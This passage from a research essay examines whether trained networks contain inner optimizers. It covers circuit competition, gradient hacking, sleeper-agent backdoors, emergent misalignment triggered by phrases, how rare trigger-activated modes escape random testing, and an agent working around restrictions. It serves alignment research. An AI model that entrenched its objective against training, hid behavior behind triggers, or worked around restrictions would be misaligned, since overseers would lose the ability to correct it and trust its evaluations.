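If search and heuristics compete in this way, a search will last if it forms early and is as accurate as the heuristics on the training data. If it is slightly less accurate in familiar situations, training can replace it with stored responses, even if the search would do much better in unfamiliar situations. Parts of the search could survive that change. In these networks, the same second-layer heads do the copying in both the memory strategy and in-context learning, so a researcher who studied only that layer could mistake the memory strategy for in-context learning.

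Weight decay may change the outcome. Varma and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Singh and others in which in-context learning faded without weight decay but stayed strong with it. They suggest that the in-context learning circuit is the more efficient one when there is enough data.

### Races, partnerships and another explanation

How quickly a circuit is learned can matter as much as how efficient it is. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a race between a memorizing circuit and one that generalizes to new tasks. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 tasks ended up memorizing, while those trained on more tasks developed the generalizing circuit. Very few ended up in between. Slowing the learning of the generalizing circuit alone moved the threshold. A planner might therefore fail to form because heuristics reduce the error first.

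*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) studied three-layer networks in which the same pattern-continuing circuit could form in three ways. Two versions shared a component and helped each other form. The third needed the same layers for other purposes and competed with both. When the starting weights were near the boundary between competing versions, small differences in those weights could decide which version formed.

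*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) explains the fading of general methods without competition between circuits. On this account, the network approaches the memorizing solution from the start, and a rough early version of that solution happens to resemble the general one. Longer training fills in the details. This may not describe the networks that Singh and colleagues studied, where the first layer visibly changed its function. But it means that early general behavior isn't enough to show that a separate general circuit existed and was then outcompeted.

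### Does gradient descent select for search?

The case for search depends on what training penalizes. Hubinger and colleagues argue that search is compact, using a maze as their example. A procedure that solves any maze takes less space to write down than the list of turns through one long maze, so training might produce the procedure even if it only ever used that maze. In the comments on *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, the post's author replies that gradient descent favors small weights, which is different from favoring short descriptions. They think evolution did favor short descriptions, because a genome has little room, but that current training methods have no such limit.

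One commenter argued that if more settings of the weights produce simple behaviors than complicated ones, training that starts from random weights should tend to find simple behaviors. The author replied with the example of a network made of a single square grid of numbers. Some grids behave more simply than others, for instance by giving many inputs the same output, but a randomly chosen grid almost never does. Neither argument shows what happens in a large trained network.

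If training favors circuits that use fewer weights, how much it disfavors search depends on the architecture. A network with loops, like the Sokoban planner, can reuse one set of weights for every step of a search, while a network without loops needs nine times as many weights for a nine-step search. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) provides some indirect support. It reproduced the rise and decline of in-context learning, and found that looped models relied more on the prompt than ordinary models of the same effective depth, sometimes at the expense of stored knowledge.

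The AI safety researcher John Wentworth gives two more reasons to expect search. Some heuristics are useful for almost any goal, so a network could learn them once and use them everywhere. Search is also recursive, since solving a problem often means solving smaller problems in the same way. Both reasons apply to search in the broad sense of general problem-solving, not in the post's narrower sense. *Searching for Search* (2022) acknowledges that researchers know little about which algorithms to expect in neural networks, or even what "search" covers.

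Training has to reach a search by small steps, even if the search would be efficient. Hubinger and colleagues note that gradient descent improves a network locally, so it can miss a good algorithm whose parts are useless on their own. This problem can be serious, as shown by the networks that struggled to learn from context until they received a finished second layer. Heuristics could solve it by providing the parts of a search before the search forms. For example, a chess network that learns to recognize threats has a component that a later search could use to judge positions.

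### Could a circuit entrench itself?

In all these cases, a circuit gains or loses strength because of its effect on the error and the penalty. A circuit that could influence training itself would be harder to remove. *Demons in Imperfect Search* (johnswentworth, 2020) compares gradient descent to a ball rolling downhill that responds only to the slope beneath it. Where two ridges push the ball in different directions, the stronger one determines which terrain it reaches next. Over time the ball could end up among ridges that keep it on their own path, even if much lower ground lies nearby. The essay calls these self-reinforcing patterns demons. Its real-world examples include genes that bias inheritance in their own favor and managers who change how their company measures performance.

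A commenter asked how this differs from getting stuck in an ordinary dip. Wentworth answered that the difference is competition between ridges, and that this requires a landscape where a ridge that steers the ball now tends to keep steering it. Wentworth didn't know what properties of a landscape would make that likely. Another commenter pointed out that a training run can restart or go back to a saved copy, so a demon could delay training but not trap it forever.

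One reader of *Demons in Imperfect Search* built a toy model of the process. Gradient descent, with some random noise, had to minimize

−*x*₀ + ε(*x*₁*s*₁ + *x*₂*s*₂ + … + *x*₁₆*s*₁₆).

Progress comes from increasing *x*₀. Each *s* is a repeating pattern of hills that depends on all the coordinates, and the matching *x* sets its strength. If a pattern pushes its own *x* upward, it gets stronger and pushes harder. For the first 2,500 steps, *x*₀ rose steadily. Then a combination of patterns began to amplify itself, and by about step 4,000 progress had stopped.

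The reader acknowledged that the model is contrived, because its formula already lets patterns strengthen themselves. Commenters doubted that the patterns actually competed, since gradient descent might get stuck on the first ridge it meets. The patterns are also features of the landscape rather than circuits that compute anything. The model shows that a feedback loop can stall gradient descent, but it gives no reason to think a planner inside a network could create one.

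### Gradient hacking

Gradient hacking is a hypothetical case where a model deliberately influences its own training to protect its objective. In the simplest version, a circuit checks whether its objective has changed and makes the model perform very badly if it has. Evan Hubinger introduced an example of this kind but no longer endorses it.

The main objection is that gradient descent adjusts every weight at once, including those of the circuit that does the checking. Its updates don't take later penalties into account. If a circuit raises the error, gradient descent weakens the circuit, its inputs, its connections to the output and the other parts' responses to it.

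An invented example shows both the strength of this objection and a limit to it. Let *g* be a number that encodes the circuit's objective and *g*₀ the value it protects. Suppose training would gain *s* for each unit by which *g* rises, while the circuit imposes a penalty of strength *k*:

error = *k*(*g* − *g*₀)² − *sg*.

Gradient descent moves *g* until the two forces balance, at *s*/(2*k*) above *g*₀. Lowering *k* there would also reduce the error, so *k* shrinks and *g* moves further away until the defense eventually disappears. If *g* stays near its balance point as *k* shrinks, the time this takes is proportional to the cube of *k*'s starting value, so a defense ten times as strong lasts a thousand times as long. Gradient descent can therefore change every weight, but some changes may take longer than the training run. Weight decay would speed this up, because it shrinks *k* whether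 or not *g* has moved.

Practical training also departs from ideal gradient descent. Developers limit the size of very large updates, average updates over many examples and sometimes use components that block the gradient. A gradient hacker might exploit any of these, but nobody has shown how one would arise. EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* summarizes the research group's long discussion about building one by hand. The discussion produced neither a good example nor a proof that none exists.

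A planner could also persist through training without acting to protect itself. If useful heuristics depend on the same weights, changing those weights raises the error, so gradient descent mostly leaves them unchanged. This protects the shared weights but not necessarily the planner's objective. Similarly, the second layer in the character-labeling networks survived while the strategy changed.

The objection is weaker for reinforcement learning, where a model's actions determine what data it trains on next. A text predictor learning from a fixed collection can't choose which passages come up, but a planner that controls an agent's actions can avoid certain situations, so the agent gets no training in them. Its behavior in those situations will then change only if training in other situations affects it.

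## Can behavior learned in one context spread to others?

Training a model in one situation often changes what it does in others. Suppose a network has a planning mode that runs only when it manages someone's investments. After further training, the mode might still run only then, or it might start to affect medical advice and small talk too. In the closest tests of this so far, researchers trained language models to behave badly in one narrow context and then examined them in others. The bad behavior sometimes spread and sometimes stayed in the original context.

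### Behavior that waits for a trigger

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) built a harmless example by training a small language model to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" came before the question and the target response agreed with the user. When such a trigger works, the model agrees nearly every time it sees the phrase. Without the phrase, it answers about 88% of questions correctly, as it did before. Anyone trying to find the phrase by testing the model would have to guess it.

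In 2024, Evan Hubinger and others tested whether safety training removes such behavior. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), they built "sleeper agents", models that acted normally until a trigger appeared and then did something harmful. The behavior survived several kinds of safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behavior to train it away. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognize their triggers better, which hid the behavior instead of removing it. The researchers had trained the behavior in deliberately, so the result shows that it can persist, but not that ordinary training would produce it.

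### Bad code leads to bad advice

Betley and colleagues (2025) found the opposite outcome, which they called emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code and no warning about the flaw. According to Scimex's *AIs behaving badly*, a science news summary, the model then wrote insecure code 80% of the time. It also gave bad answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting that AI should enslave humans, 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model.

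In most studies of this effect, another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish.

Betley and colleagues also trained two control groups, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). One group learned from secure code written for the same requests. The other learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither group became broadly misaligned in the original tests, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause broad misalignment. It seems to have mattered that the code would harm someone who hadn't asked for it. Models trained on only 500 different examples also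 showed little misalignment, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect after training GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice first suggested robbing a bank.

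### How small can the cause be?

Developers often train a model by freezing its original weights and adding a small trainable correction, called an adapter. The smallest kind, a rank-one adapter, changes the output of one weight matrix *W* from *Wx* to

*Wx* + (*a* · *x*)*b*.

Here *x* is the list of numbers entering the matrix, and *a* and *b* are lists that training adjusts. The adapter multiplies *b* by *a* · *x*, a single number that measures how strongly the input matches *a*, and adds the result to the output. A 5,000 by 5,000 matrix *W* contains 25 million weights, while the adapter contains 10,000.

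Wang and colleagues report that Turner, Soligo and others (2025) produced emergent misalignment with a single adapter on one weight matrix. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect with a rank-one adapter in a model with 14 billion weights.

Adding a fixed pattern to a model's activity can have a similar effect without changing the weights. Wang and colleagues split the activity in GPT-4o's middle layer into 2.1 million features and looked for those that became more active after training on bad advice. The most influential one normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding this feature's pattern to the original model's activity made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activity suppressed their bad answers. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent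 Misalignment* (2026) likewise reports that a pattern derived from one narrow task caused broad misalignment, though the severity varied considerably between models.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) looked for the attention heads involved in emergent misalignment. Haseeb and Tahir trained three copies of a model with 3 billion weights, each on a different kind of harmful advice, and selected five of the 576 heads in each copy. They then replaced the outputs of those five heads with the outputs of the same heads in the original model.

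| Training data | Misaligned answers | With five selected heads replaced | With five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Three of the five heads were the same in all three copies. These heads seem to carry much of the effect, but the test used only nine questions, and the effect may begin elsewhere because training changed every layer.

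### Is the small component an optimizer?

These experiments show that a small component can shift a whole model's behavior. The harmful answers remain coherent, so the component redirects the model rather than breaking it. But the experiments do not show that the component is an optimizer. A rank-one adapter clearly isn't one, because it computes a single number and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number, without comparing alternatives. It might activate a search elsewhere in the model, but none of these studies identified one.

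Wang and colleagues propose that harmful behavior can spread without the model acquiring a new goal. A language model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text, including malicious ones. Later training on examples of bad code or bad advice makes the malicious characters more influential, because this lowers the error on those examples. The same characters also say harmful things about other subjects.

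Giordani (2025) argues instead, in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, that the narrow training erodes earlier safety training. In one example, the model trained on insecure code assigned about the same probability to a harmful answer as the base model, which had not yet been trained to be a helpful assistant. The assistant model assigned that answer a much lower probability. However, Wang and colleagues also took a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests and trained it on bad advice, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did. So the loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation. In both accounts, the narrow training brings out behavior that the model could already produce.

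### How far does the behavior spread?

Learned behavior spreads unevenly to other contexts. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared the original model's activity on each test question with its average activity on the training questions. The more the two differed, the less harmful the trained model's answers were, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). They calculated this from the layer with the best results and from averages over small groups of questions, so the measure predicts single answers less well. When they rewrote the training examples from advice into code, or from code into advice, while keeping the content, the rate of misalignment fell by about half on average.

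The component responsible in one model may not be responsible in another. Li and colleagues trained a model on bad medical advice, and 4.5% of its answers were misaligned. Removing the pattern of activity associated with its own misalignment reduced this to 1.3%. Removing the pattern found in a model trained on insecure code instead raised it to 15.3%. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also reports that such patterns are specific to their domains. The heads that Haseeb and Tahir found in all three copies are consistent with this, because all three had learned from advice, and Li and colleagues found similar patterns among models trained on advice.

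Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviors had increased. If one planner with one goal had caused the misalignment in every case, the results would probably have been more consistent.

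Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, asked why some contexts confine a behavior better than others. They trained 120 models, each under one of 15 system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's message), to show one of four behaviors, such as mentioning goblins. Models trained to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant" also did so under most other prompts, while models trained under some more unusual prompts rarely mentioned them under other prompts. In general, a behavior spread less if its training prompt put the model in a state further from its default. This correlation averaged 0.72 in one model family and 0.59 in the other.

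Zhao and colleagues then trained a model to answer under a "playful" prompt as it would by default, before teaching it new behaviors under that prompt. Flattery learned under the prompt was normally 26 percentage points more common there than elsewhere, but the extra training reduced the difference to 5.6 points. By this reasoning, a planner that develops during ordinary assistant training is more likely to affect other tasks than one that develops under an unusual prompt.

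OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the reward used to train ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality favored metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. Yet as mentions increased during training with the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. Some of the model's outputs then became training data for later models. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5, which never had it, mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4 did without it. A planning strategy rewarded in one mode could also spread through training data that the model had written.

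### How well do triggers confine behavior?

Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing many good examples with bad ones can hide the spread of bad behavior without preventing it. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, at most 2.1% of answers to the usual test questions were misaligned. But when the researchers asked for each answer as a Python string, which resembled the code examples, misalignment reached 22.3% in GPT-4o and 31.2% in GPT-4.1, with just 20% insecure code in the mixture.

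The same method exposed misalignment in one of the original control groups, GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code meant for teaching. These models looked harmless on ordinary questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the question mentioned preparing materials for a class. Models trained on secure code remained harmless in both cases, and the effect was close to zero in GPT-4o.

Attempts to repair a model can look more successful than they are. Wang and colleagues reduced the misalignment of a model trained on insecure code to about 0.1% with only 120 examples of secure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o for much longer, on 10,000 good conversations, but still got misaligned answers in 0.41% of cases when they asked for a Python string. That was about ten times the rate without that cue. Rao and colleagues at first thought that repaired models resisted further bad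 training, but the resistance largely disappeared once they made the good and bad examples equally long.

A behavior may stay confined to the context it was learned in even when the training data contains no good examples. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) trained three models only on harmful medical advice. Every request ended with a trigger, an instruction to put the answer between two tags. With that instruction, 12.2% to 22.8% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.0% to 1.0% without it. Reworded versions of the instruction still produced misaligned answers, about half as often as the original wording did. For financial advice, 6.25% to 16.25% of answers were misaligned without a trigger, which Saxena attributes to the overlap between financial concepts and general knowledge.

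A model that responds to a trigger also doesn't necessarily have a separate circuit for it. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that triggers that make a model switch to another language work largely through attention heads the model already uses for that language. Whether harmful triggers also reuse existing circuits is still unknown.

### Rare modes and expected harm

Suppose an optimizing mode is active in 1 of 10,000 conversations. Its average influence on the model is tiny, but its expected harm per conversation is

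frequency × chance of a harmful act when active × harm done.

A mode that appears in one of every 10,000 conversations contributes as much expected harm as a flaw present in all of them if the mode's harm is 10,000 times as great and both are equally likely to cause harm when present.

Even a small amount of leakage can change this calculation. The table applies Saxena's results for medical advice to a million conversations, with one answer each and the trigger in 100 of them. Saxena chose questions that tend to provoke bad answers, so the real numbers would probably be lower.

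| Model | Misaligned answers with the trigger | Misaligned answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 23 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 | 2,000 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 | 10,000 |

In the Gemma model, the leaked answers would do more total harm unless each triggered answer was about 820 times as harmful as a leaked one. That is possible if a leaked answer is merely rude and the triggered mode operates when the model controls payments or a power grid. The calculation also ignores that small effects can add up within one long task. The zero rate for Qwen is uncertain too, because Saxena tested only 400 answers without the trigger. Finding none misaligned is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.75%, or 7,500 in a million.

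Random testing would probably miss the mode if it is active in only 1 in 10,000 conversations. A sample of 1,000 conversations has a 90% chance of containing no case where it is active, and testers would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one. If the mode misbehaves in only 22.8% of the conversations where it is active, as the Qwen model did, they would need about 131,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it misbehave. These figures assume that the trigger comes up only by accident, but someone who knows the trigger can activate the mode in every conversation.

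## Does a small influence add up over many steps?

A part that barely changes any single output can still affect the result of a long task if it always pushes in the same direction. A language model reads its own earlier output, and an agent also changes files, accounts and websites, so each step starts from the results of earlier ones. Even a circuit in the late layers, which hardly affects later tokens directly, can therefore have a lasting influence through the tokens and actions it helps choose.

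### A steady push against random errors

Suppose an agent divides orders between two equally good suppliers, A and B. On each order, the agent's heuristics make a random error of about $20, equally likely to favor either supplier. An optimizing part of the agent also shifts $1 to B on every order.

After *T* orders, a steady bias *b* adds up to *bT*. Random errors grow more slowly because they partly cancel. If *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the errors on two orders, the square of their sum is

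(*e*₁ + *e*₂)² = *e*₁² + *e*₂² + 2*e*₁*e*₂.

If the errors are independent and average zero, the last term also averages zero. Each order then adds *s*² to the average squared total, where *s* is the typical size (standard deviation) of one error. After *T* orders the average squared total is *Ts*², so the typical total is *s*√*T*. The bias catches up when

*bT* = *s*√*T*, which means *T* = (*s*/*b*)².

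Here *b* is one twentieth of *s*, so the two are equal after 400 orders.

| Orders | Total from the bias | Typical total from errors | Chance that B comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $20 | 52% |
| 100 | $100 | $200 | 69% |
| 400 | $400 | $400 | 84% |
| 1,600 | $1,600 | $800 | 98% |

The last column assumes that the errors follow a bell curve. The part's average effect on each order stays at $1, but as orders accumulate, the total becomes more likely to move in the direction the part pushes, much as a small group that always votes together can decide a close election.

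A push of 0.1 logits produces the same ratio when the heuristics are evenly split between two options. It raises the chance of the favored option from 50% to 52.5%, a shift of 0.025, and the standard deviation of a single yes-or-no choice is 0.5. If the heuristics instead put the other option 3 logits ahead, the push raises the chance only from 4.7% to 5.2%, and it takes about 2,200 choices for the accumulated bias to match the random variation. In a network that always takes the higher-scoring option, the push would change none of those choices.

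### Errors that don't cancel

The square root depends on the errors being independent, which is doubtful for a model that reads its own output. If the agent misreads a contract at the start, every later order may be wrong in the same direction. Suppose every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. The typical total is then

*s*√(*T* + *T*(*T* − 1)ρ),

which over a long task grows almost in proportion to *T*, as the bias does. The bias can overtake the errors only if ρ is below (*b*/*s*)², or 1/400 in this example. Correlation that fades quickly is much less of an obstacle. If each error has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before and the link weakens by half with every further step, the bias catches up after about 1,200 orders.

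Later steps may also correct earlier ones. If the agent notices an imbalance between the suppliers and removes 10% of it with each order, the bias levels off at $10 and the typical error at $46. The table compares these cases after 1,600 orders.

| Assumption | Bias | Typical error | Bias ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | $1,600 | $800 | 2.0 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between neighbors, then fading | $1,600 | $1,390 | 1.2 |
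| Correlation of 0.01 between all pairs | $1,600 | $3,300 | 0.5 |
| 10% of the imbalance removed at each order | $10 | $46 | 0.2 |

Removing even 0.5% of the imbalance at each order keeps the bias from overtaking the errors. Amplifying the imbalance can have the same result. If it grows by 1% per order, for example because the favored supplier offers discounts, the bias never exceeds 71% of the typical error. The bias and the errors both become huge, but the earliest errors have the longest time to grow, so chance at the start largely decides which supplier wins.

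Heuristics can also have steady biases. If they lean $2 toward supplier A on every order, an optimizing part that adds $1 toward B falls further behind with each order. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI testing organization METR, contains some evidence of consistent errors. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were an independent coin toss, six attempts at a task would all agree only 3% of the time. These results compare whole attempts, so they don't measure the correlation between steps, but they suggest that many failures have a lasting cause.

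These calculations also assume that the optimizing part pushes without responding to the current situation. A planner that can read the situation could push harder when the agent is far from its target and stop when the agent reaches it, correcting the heuristics' errors in the planner's favor. Suppose that at each step the heuristics remove 10% of any imbalance, while the planner closes 0.5% of the distance to its own target. The agent settles about 5% of the way to that target (0.5 ÷ 10.5). Over a long task, the relative strength of the two corrections matters more than the number of steps.

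### Do long tasks bring out a steady bias?

Researchers can separate steady errors from random ones by giving a model the same task many times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, usually collected at least 30 attempts at each question or coding task and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error that remains after averaging over the attempts, and variance measures how much the attempts differ. If the supplier example were typical, variance would fall from 50% of the error after 400 steps to 20% after 1,600. Hägele and colleagues found the opposite in Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family, where variance made up a larger share of the error when the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Longer tasks are usually harder, but the pattern also held between longer and shorter attempts at the same task.

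This counts against a strong steady bias in those tasks, though there was little reason to expect one. Most of the tasks had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that training hadn't meaningfully rewarded the wrong goal. The result also fits the idea that errors within an attempt are correlated. If an early random choice sends the rest of an attempt in one direction, variance can grow as fast as the square of the bias. The paper doesn't test what causes the pattern.

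In one experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained transformers of several sizes to imitate a hand-written optimizer as it moved step by step toward the lowest point of a function. As the models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. They seem to have learned where the optimizer was heading sooner than they learned to follow it reliably. A network could therefore contain a well-aimed search and still carry out its plans erratically.

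Averaging several answers can make a steady bias more important. When Hägele and colleagues averaged *E* answers from o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to 1/*E* and bias stayed the same. If the purchasing agent averaged 16 independent proposals for each order, its typical random error would fall from $20 to $5 per order, and the accumulated $1 bias would equal the typical accumulated random error after 25 orders instead of 400. Agents often can't average this way, because they can't undo one action to try another.

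The paper concludes that advanced AI systems are more likely to fail inconsistently than to pursue a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that this doesn't follow from a high share of variance in a model's error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent, but that score would not be evidence against it coherently pursuing harmful goals. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* also argues that the experiments don't settle whether the conclusion is true.

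The measure is especially unsuited to an optimizing part that works only some of the time. Suppose a planner takes over in 10% of attempts and always causes the same error *d*, while the other attempts have no error. The average error is 0.1*d*, so bias² is 0.01*d*² and the variance is 0.09*d*². Variance makes up 90% of the mean squared error, even though every failure serves the same goal.

### A few tokens where the reasoning branches

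A small push matters most where the model is undecided, and such places are a minority. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured this with entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*,

where the sum runs over the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. In more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition math problems, about half had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% had an entropy above 0.672. Tokens with low entropy mostly completed words, code or formulas. Those with high entropy were often words such as "however", "because" and "suppose", where the reasoning could take a different direction. Wang and colleagues call them forking tokens.

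They tested how much these tokens matter by changing the temperature, a number that divides the logits before the model turns them into probabilities. A high temperature makes choices more random. Lowering the temperature only at forking tokens hurt the model's math scores much more than lowering it only elsewhere. Raising it at forking tokens worked much better than raising it elsewhere, which could turn the text into nonsense.

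The forks also matter for reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues updated a model with 32 billion weights using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, and it averaged 70.7% on six math tests, compared with 66.6% when they used every token. In a model with 8 billion weights the difference was only half a point, and training on the other 80% of tokens gave much worse results. An optimizing part that affected only the forks could therefore have a large effect on what the model learns, though Wang and colleagues didn't look for such a part.

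*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar concentration. In a small test on 2,048 tokens of math, 70% of the change that reinforcement learning made was in the 10% of tokens with the highest entropy. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found the same skewed distribution in two large collections of math solutions. In *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026), about a quarter of tokens had high entropy, and these were more common in failed attempts than successful ones.

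But high entropy doesn't make a token important. According to *TreeAdv* (2026), some high-entropy positions involve only spaces, brackets or other formatting, where a different choice rarely changes the meaning. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) found that high-entropy tokens cluster in short, uncertain stretches, so several of them may belong to one decision. *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?* (2026) tested which tokens a model needs to reason correctly by removing them, and found that their importance had almost no correlation with entropy (less than 0.07 on a set of math problems). The two kinds of result are compatible, because a model may need a token that it was always going to write. Removing tokens is a better way to find the ones the model needs, while entropy is a better guide to where a small push could change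 its direction.

Unequal steps change the arithmetic. If step *i* has weight *w*ᵢ, the total bias is *b*Σ*w*ᵢ and the typical error is *s*√(Σ*w*ᵢ²), so the task has the same ratio of bias to error as one with

(Σ*w*ᵢ)² / Σ*w*ᵢ²

equal steps. Suppose 16 of 1,600 steps each count 100 times as much as any other. The task is then equivalent to only about 63 equal steps, and a bias of one twentieth of *s* reaches 40% of the typical error instead of twice its size.

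A part that could recognize the 16 decisive steps would do much better. If the heuristics are evenly split at those steps, the part could get its way on about 12 of them instead of 8 by pushing 1 logit on each, while chance typically shifts the count by about 2. That is almost as reliable as pushing by 0.1 logits on 1,600 equal steps, and it takes a tenth of the total push. Good timing can therefore make up for weak influence, but only if the part can tell which choices matter.

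### How long are the tasks that models complete?

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. METR puts it at about 2 hours and 17 minutes for an agent based on GPT-5. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks changed the estimated doubling time of these horizons by less than 10%, but could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3. If that factor applied to a measured horizon of 16 hours, the true horizon could be anywhere from about 7 to 37 hours.

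These hours measure how long a skilled person would need, not how long the model runs or how many steps it takes. METR notes that agents are usually several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. But a single answer can still involve many steps. The 32-billion-weight model that Wang and colleagues trained on forking tokens wrote about 12,200 tokens per problem on one math competition. If a fifth of those were forks, each answer would contain about 2,400, six times the 400 in the supplier example. Whether a small bias decides the outcome therefore depends less on the length of the task than on how the errors are related and whether anything corrects them.

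Long tasks probably require a lot of correction. METR's typical example is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems. An agent that let its mistakes pile up would seldom finish. But testing removes only the deviations it can detect. An agent might fix every bug and still choose the same company's software whenever two products work equally well. Such a bias could add up over a task, and across thousands of tasks, without making any of them fail.

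Agents that persist after an obstacle take more steps in which a bias can act. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude mostly worked around a restriction instead of stopping. These cases don't show whether one part of the network or the whole of it was responsible. A planner might have kept searching for another route to its goal, but the same actions could come from a heuristic such as "if one tool fails, try another", or from many components that each make continuing slightly more likely. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to disable a suspected planner just after the agent meets an obstacle and see whether the agent still looks for a way around it.

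## What does the division between planning and habit in brains show?

Neuroscientists have run experiments of this kind on animals and people by disabling brain areas that support planning and observing what changes. Their theories distinguish two ways of choosing. In model-based control, a person or animal chooses by using a learned model of the world to predict where each action would lead. In model-free control, the choice depends on stored values, each a single number that summarizes how well an action has turned out before. For example, a commuter who hears that a bridge is closed would work out another route under model-based control, but under model-free control would drive to the bridge anyway because that road has always been quick.

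Model-based control is a form of search. Model-free control compares stored numbers but predicts nothing, so it is close to a heuristic.

### Rats that keep pressing the lever

The classic test for distinguishing planning from habit changes what a reward is worth. Researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever and then enter a food tray to collect a pellet. Later they make the pellets less attractive by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by pairing them with illness. Then they give the rat the lever again but deliver no food, so it can't learn anything new from pressing. A rat that predicts the pellet should press less, while a rat that relies on a stored value for pressing should carry on because that value hasn't changed. Drummond and Niv (2024) present the two predictions as a dispute between the psychologists Edward Tolman and Edward Thorndike.

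Rats plan or act from habit depending on their training. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) summarizes evidence that moderately trained rats press a lever less for food that has been devalued, while extensively trained rats keep pressing. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, leaves even extensively trained rats responsive to the food's value. Damage to the prelimbic cortex, at the front of the brain, makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to it. Either system can evidently control the behavior when the other is damaged.

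Long training doesn't always produce a habit. Rats that learn two actions for two different foods still adjust after extensive training. Extensively trained rats also adjust when the action is entering the food tray, the step closest to the reward, though the evidence for this is weaker.

### Control by the more certain system

Daw, Niv and Dayan propose that each system estimates an action's value and how uncertain that estimate is, and that the brain uses the less uncertain estimate. A planner makes good use of limited experience, because one discovery about the food tray immediately changes its estimate for every action that leads there. Stored values update more slowly, because the change spreads back only one action at a time. But each step of planning adds some computational error, which looking up a stored value avoids.

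Their simulations therefore reproduced the pattern seen in the rats. Planning controlled lever pressing early in training, and habit took over later. Planning kept control of entering the tray, which needs one less step of prediction. It also kept control when there were two actions and two foods, because the rat then had less experience with each and the stored values stayed unreliable.

In this model, the planning and habit systems pursue the same reward, and habit controls behavior when it is likely to be the better guide. Some economists had instead described impulsive processes as interfering with a rational planner.

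### The two-step task

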